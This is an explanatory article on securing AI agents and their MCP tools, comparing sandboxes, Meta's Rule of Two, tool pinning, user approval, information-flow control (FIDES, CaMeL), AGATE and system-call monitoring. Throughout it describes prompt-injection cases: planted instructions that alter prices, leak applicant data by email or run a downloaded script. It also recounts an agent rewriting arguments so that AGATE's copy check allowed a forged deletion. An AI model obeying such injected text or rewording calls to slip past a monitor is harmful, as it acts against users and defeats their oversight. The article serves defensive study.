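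Checking the results is harder. Oliveira and Fiser had an agent based on Google's Gemini read the code of more than 19,000 repositories. The number of reported flaws then fell at each stage:

1. The first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. A second agent, using the same model with instructions to be critical, kept just over 15,000.
3. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
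4. The researchers examined the 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

About one report in 25 from the random sample led to a confirmed flaw. Of the 438 that reached the human reviewers, 56.4% were wrong because the agent had ignored the context. For instance, it would report that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database when the server already allowed the same caller to change it. The models thus had trouble judging what a piece of code can do in its actual surroundings, and the same difficulty makes these flaws hard for people to foresee. They also reported missing logins in 17% of instances after the researchers had told them not to.

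Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable flaws. This range is shaky because they applied the share of reports that proved correct, 4.1%, to the number of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 or so reports from the second stage gives about 610 flaws, before allowing for any that the third agent wrongly rejected. The number of affected repositories could be lower, since one repository can have several flaws.

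Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and newer models may handle context better. In Ananto and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, raised no alert about the server that runs AppleScript on request, apparently because running scripts was the server's purpose. VIPER-MCP, CodeQL and Cisco's scanner all flagged that server. Sonnet 5 also flagged seven tools on the Sitecore server, which ToFu could not test properly without a login. The researchers did not confirm those seven, so the example shows that a model can search code that a running test cannot reach, but not how accurately.

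Attackers can use the same methods, and wrong reports probably waste less of their time. An attacker can test each suspected flaw automatically and discard the ones that fail, while a maintainer who receives 25 reports has to read them all to find the one that matters. None of these studies observed attackers, so any increase in their pace is inferred from how few resources the search now needs. Defenders have better access. They can get past the login page that stopped ToFu, run the code on their own servers, and list the tools installed together, which an outsider usually has to guess.

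## Defences and what they cost

A language model can find a suspected flaw in minutes, but maintainers often take weeks to fix one, and some dangerous tool chains contain no faulty code to fix. Operators therefore have to combine several kinds of defence. The table starts with checks inside a single tool and ends with rules that cover a whole chain of calls.

| Defence | Code flaw | Unsafe combination | Malicious component |
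|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the tool's code | Remove it | Help only if a component is also faulty | No effect |
| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
| Separate tools and credentials | Limit the damage | Break the chain | Limit what it can reach |
| Pinned and signed definitions | No effect, and may delay a fix | No effect | Reveal later changes |
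| User approval | Rarely helps | Can stop the last step | Can stop a visible call |
| Rules on data flow | Keep some hostile arguments away | Block forbidden flows | Little effect on code running outside the rules |

### How quickly maintainers repair tools

Adding the missing check to a tool's code removes the flaw for everyone who installs the new version. Of the 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers that Shi and colleagues examined, maintainers had fixed 41, after an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data, and nobody had responded to three of them.

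The 37-day average understates how long maintainers took to fix flaws, because it leaves out the flaws they had not fixed. It also covers only the time until the corrected code appears, and users may install it much later. Four of the 41 repairs (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable.

Many repairs were substantial. They changed an average of 204 lines of code across three or four files, though a few large rewrites could have raised that average considerably. In three cases the maintainers removed the feature.

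### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

An operator can limit the damage from a flaw before anyone knows it exists. A sandbox, for example, runs a tool in an isolated environment with access to only certain files and network addresses. Sandboxing helps against all three kinds of vulnerability because the limits apply regardless of what causes the tool's behaviour.

Many agents have no such limits. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that skills and plugins in OpenClaw and similar agents get all the agent's privileges when they load. A skill that needs one configuration file can therefore read every file the agent can.

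Attackers must also be unable to change the limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that users, administrators and developers should set an agent's permissions, and that outside content must never be able to widen them. Windsurf violated this principle when text from a web page led its agent to add a server to the configuration file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends preventing agents from changing security settings at all, and having a person check what an agent saves to its long-term memory.

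The main drawback of a sandbox is that it blocks ordinary work until someone makes an exception. For instance, an agent that installs software needs to reach a package registry. If the operator allows that, the sandbox will also let in altered packages, such as the malicious LiteLLM releases. It could still stop such a package from sending stolen keys to an address the operator has not allowed.

Restricting one tool may also lead an agent to do the same damage with another. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw installation where the number of attack chains that used a reading tool rose from three to eight after the operators restricted command execution. This is a reason to test the other tools, but without a matched comparison it does not show how often such a shift happens.

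### Keeping tools and credentials apart

An unsafe combination is harmless if its parts never meet. *L3M* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write:

1. A small program fetches the report and gives it to a separate reader, a model with no files, tools or network access.
2. The program asks the reader whether the report describes a fault in one part of the software.
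3. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear".
4. The main agent receives that word and never sees the report.

An attacker who takes control of the reader can change the word but cannot give the main agent instructions. However, this also stops the main agent from following the report's steps for reproducing the bug, unless a person or another program passes them on.

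Separating credentials also limits what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. If an agent uses the same database password to read and delete records, the database has no way to reject a deletion when the user asked only for a report. A read-only account would block the deletion even if the model requested it.

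### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of separation into a design rule. It allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that manages email. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no private data. The developer could restrict C by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft.

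The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta, which is about theft, because C includes changing data. But its protection against corrupted data depends on how the developer interprets B. Suppose a shop's agent reads suppliers' web pages and updates a public price list. The list contains no secrets, so the developer decides that the agent has only A and C and lets it run unsupervised. A supplier can then corrupt the list without stealing anything, by hiding instructions on its page that make the agent raise the prices of a rival's products.

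Meta says that an injection into an agent with only A and C has "no meaningful impact". That is reasonable for a test environment but not for the price list, which customers rely on. A more careful developer would count the list as a sensitive system, so the agent would have all three properties and need supervision. The rule therefore works against corruption if developers consider what an agent could damage as well as what it could reveal, but the phrase "private data" does not prompt them to consider damage.

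A carrier can also connect two sessions that each follow the rule. An agent with A and C could save text from a web page in a shared file, and another with B and C could later mistake that file for the company's own document. To prevent this, the second agent has to treat the file as untrustworthy input.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions and gives hypothetical examples but no measurements of how well it works. Meta also acknowledges that some useful agents will not fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

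### Pinned and signed tool definitions

Pinning protects against a tool that changes after approval. The application stores a fingerprint of the name, description and argument schema that the user approved, and asks for approval again if any of them changes. A signature shows who published a definition or package.

Neither pinning nor a valid signature shows that a tool is safe. A pinned tool may have been malicious from the start, or may run remote code that its developer can change. The malicious LiteLLM release in October had a valid signature. Pinning also doesn't prevent unsafe combinations, because tools can be unsafe together even when each is exactly as its developer intended.

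The drawback is extra work whenever a tool changes. Users have to review legitimate updates too, and a user who puts off an update may keep running a version with a known flaw.

### User approval and fatigue

Asking the user to approve a sensitive call can stop an attack that every other defence has missed, but only if the user recognises the attack, which is often difficult. In Cyata's attack on the Git server, the last call only staged a file, and its arguments looked normal.

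Frequent approval requests may also teach people to click without reading. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. Neither measured how often this happens. Anthropic found that experienced users are more likely than new ones to let the agent run without asking for approval. Fatigue could explain this, but those users may also have learned to trust the agent or to run it in a sandbox.

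More specific approvals are safer but lead to more approval requests. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments of a call, so permission to email Anna does not cover sending the same message to someone else. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses.

### How information-flow control works

Some defences try to recognise injected text, but Nasr and Carlini's *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026) found that attackers who adapt to such filters can get past them. Information-flow control avoids having to judge whether text is malicious. It tracks where data came from and who may see it, then limits what the application can do with it. Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe a version that works as follows:

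1. Each piece of data carries a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it.
2. Anything made from several pieces inherits the strictest labels. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.
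3. The model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, because there is no precise way to trace which parts influenced it.
4. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy might allow a payment only if no untrusted data influenced the call. Another might allow a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

The third step limits what agents can do, because once the model reads a single web page, all its later calls count as untrusted. The researchers' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then have the email tool send the variable's contents without seeing them. If the model needs information from the text, a second model with no tools can read it and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

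### The patch chain under these rules

One reasonable policy would treat the four steps of Wu and colleagues' patch example like this:

| Step | What the tool receives | Label on the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Words from the user's request (trusted) | Untrusted pages | Allow |
| Download | An address from a page (untrusted) | Untrusted text | Allow if the address is public |
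| Write | The downloaded text (untrusted) | Untrusted script | Allow in a temporary folder |
| Run | The path of the script | None, because it does not run | Block |

The last decision, whether to run the script, requires care because the model may have chosen the file's name before any outside text arrived. The path is then trusted although the script is not. Costa and colleagues' example policy for sensitive actions checks the labels of the call and its arguments, so by itself it could let the script run. The policy for a code-running tool also has to look up the file's label. That works only if the label was saved with the file, and a program that copies files without using the assistant's tools would probably lose it.

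The same policy blocks a genuine patch from the project's own website, because its text comes from outside too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe another ordinary request that would fail. A user asks an assistant to find and set up a popular Python project, which requires running a stranger's code.

An operator could label the project's official site as trusted, but the label would then cover any official release that an attacker had compromised. The operator could also ask the user to approve the final step, which works only if the user can tell a safe script from a harmful one.

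### What FIDES stopped and which tasks it lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every malicious task for the same environment. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

Using GPT-4o without policies, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks and FIDES carried out 21. With policies, neither carried out any. The policies therefore blocked the injected tasks, and FIDES made it possible to complete more of the user's tasks while the policies were in force.

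The zeros depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. The researchers inspected these and rejected them, excluding cases where the policy permitted the action or the attacker changed only some text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a similar case with another system, in which the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted planted reviews that recommended a different one. This does not break the policy, but it could still mislead a user.

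The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers emphasise the eight-point gain over an ordinary agent with the same policies, but an operator who has no policies would see a 34-point fall. Some of that fall came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and the gain over an ordinary agent rose to 16 points with OpenAI's o1. Newer models may do better, but they cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so FIDES blocked legitimate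 payments and changes to account details.

A system can recover some of this loss by helping the agent find a permitted way to continue after a blocked call. *APPA* (2026) tested this approach and reports that its agents completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one version of FIDES. APPA's developers ran the comparison and note that it covers only the FIDES settings they chose.

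FIDES also assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it was not designed to stop tool poisoning. An attacker who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something from their order, and FIDES does not hide timing or message sizes, which can reveal the subject of a conversation. Untrusted text can also corrupt an answer without changing any tool call. For example, an email could cause the second model to return an empty summary.

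### CaMeL plans before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a Python program containing the tool calls that the task may need.
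2. A second model with no privileged tools handles outside text, for example by summarising an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the security policies before each tool call.

Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new tool call. If the user asks for a summary and the program contains no call to the email tool, an injected instruction to email a file fails.

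This separation alone would not stop the patch attack. The user asked for a patch, so the program already contains the search, download, write and run calls. The attacker's script would run unless a policy blocked untrusted files from running. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL's normal policies cut the success rate of attacks using false data from 49.1% to 23.1%, and strict policies cut it to zero, although complete policies are hard to write.

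*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test on AgentDojo, in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) found almost the same completion rate. CaMeL also used 6.09 million tokens in that comparison, more than twice as many as either of two other defences, Progent (2.60 million) and DRIFT (2.37 million).

These figures come from developers of competing defences, and SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do. *MetaPermit* (2026), also about a competing defence, suggests why so many tasks failed. In 5,581 of the paper's tests, CaMeL prevented the attack but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of those, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, often after retrieving the information it needed. A model that writes more complete programs should therefore complete more tasks.

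### When several agents share the work

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original designers, showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had placed an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated it as data, but the coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the summary to the attacker.

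Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Using CaMeL on each agent leaves a demonstrated gap, but the attacks in the benchmark rarely exploited it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected systems, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

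Strict labels can also spread until they block much of the system's work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without using language models. The simulated agents permanently kept every sensitive label they encountered. Sending data through a central coordinator spread the labels further than direct connections did, by about five percentage points with five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task.

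Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced label creep. Adding agents also helped, but created more connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. They counted the calls that carry a sensitive label, not the tasks that fail.

This tracking costs money when it involves a second model. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that use web browsers, and estimates that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with the defence, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. The estimates exclude discounts for cached text. FIDES also needs extra model calls for some tasks, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

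### AGATE checks copied text

AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues, checks tool calls at the point where the orchestrator runs a tool. It does not use a language model or require the agent to be redesigned. It first checks whether the operator or the user has authorised the call. A claim on a web page that the user has approved a refund does not count as authorisation. AGATE then compares the call's arguments with text the agent has read, and blocks the call if they share fragments that the policy does not allow to be sent to that destination.

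Matching text is simpler than tracking labels through the model but also easier to defeat. One test used a simulated tool and a forged note giving the user's approval to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because it detected copied text. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and AGATE allowed the next call.

The evaluation doesn't give a reliable figure for how many attacks AGATE stops. The researchers ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two orchestrators, for 252 runs. Twelve scenarios involved business tools such as refunds and messaging. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record problems, the agent made the targeted kind of call in all 12. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, it did so in two, and one of the blocked calls was a legitimate message. However, the instruction carrying the scenario's content reached the agent only on OpenCode, so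 the agent might have made fewer calls on DeepSeek Harness even without AGATE.

AGATE also interfered with ordinary work. In 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, it blocked at least one call. Of the eight blocked calls, five reused text for a legitimate purpose, two involved mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly followed the policy. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, or how much AGATE slowed the agent down. They reconstructed records of 5,033 events in 0.24 seconds, but only after the agent had finished.

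### Effects the orchestrator cannot see

AGATE, like other defences at this point, detects the call that starts a program but may miss what the program does next. In an earlier test with OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues found an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished and never appeared in AGATE's records. A script could use such a delay to change files or contact another machine after the orchestrator has received a normal result.

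Monitoring the operating system can reveal some of these effects. *AgentSpy* (2026) records system calls, which are the requests programs make to open files, connect to a network or change their privileges. If a script opens a private login key and connects to an unfamiliar server, AgentSpy reports both actions and the program responsible. It checks the calls after recording them, so the key may already have left the machine when the alert appears. It also has to run on the machine where the action takes place, so a user cannot use it to monitor an MCP server that someone else operates.
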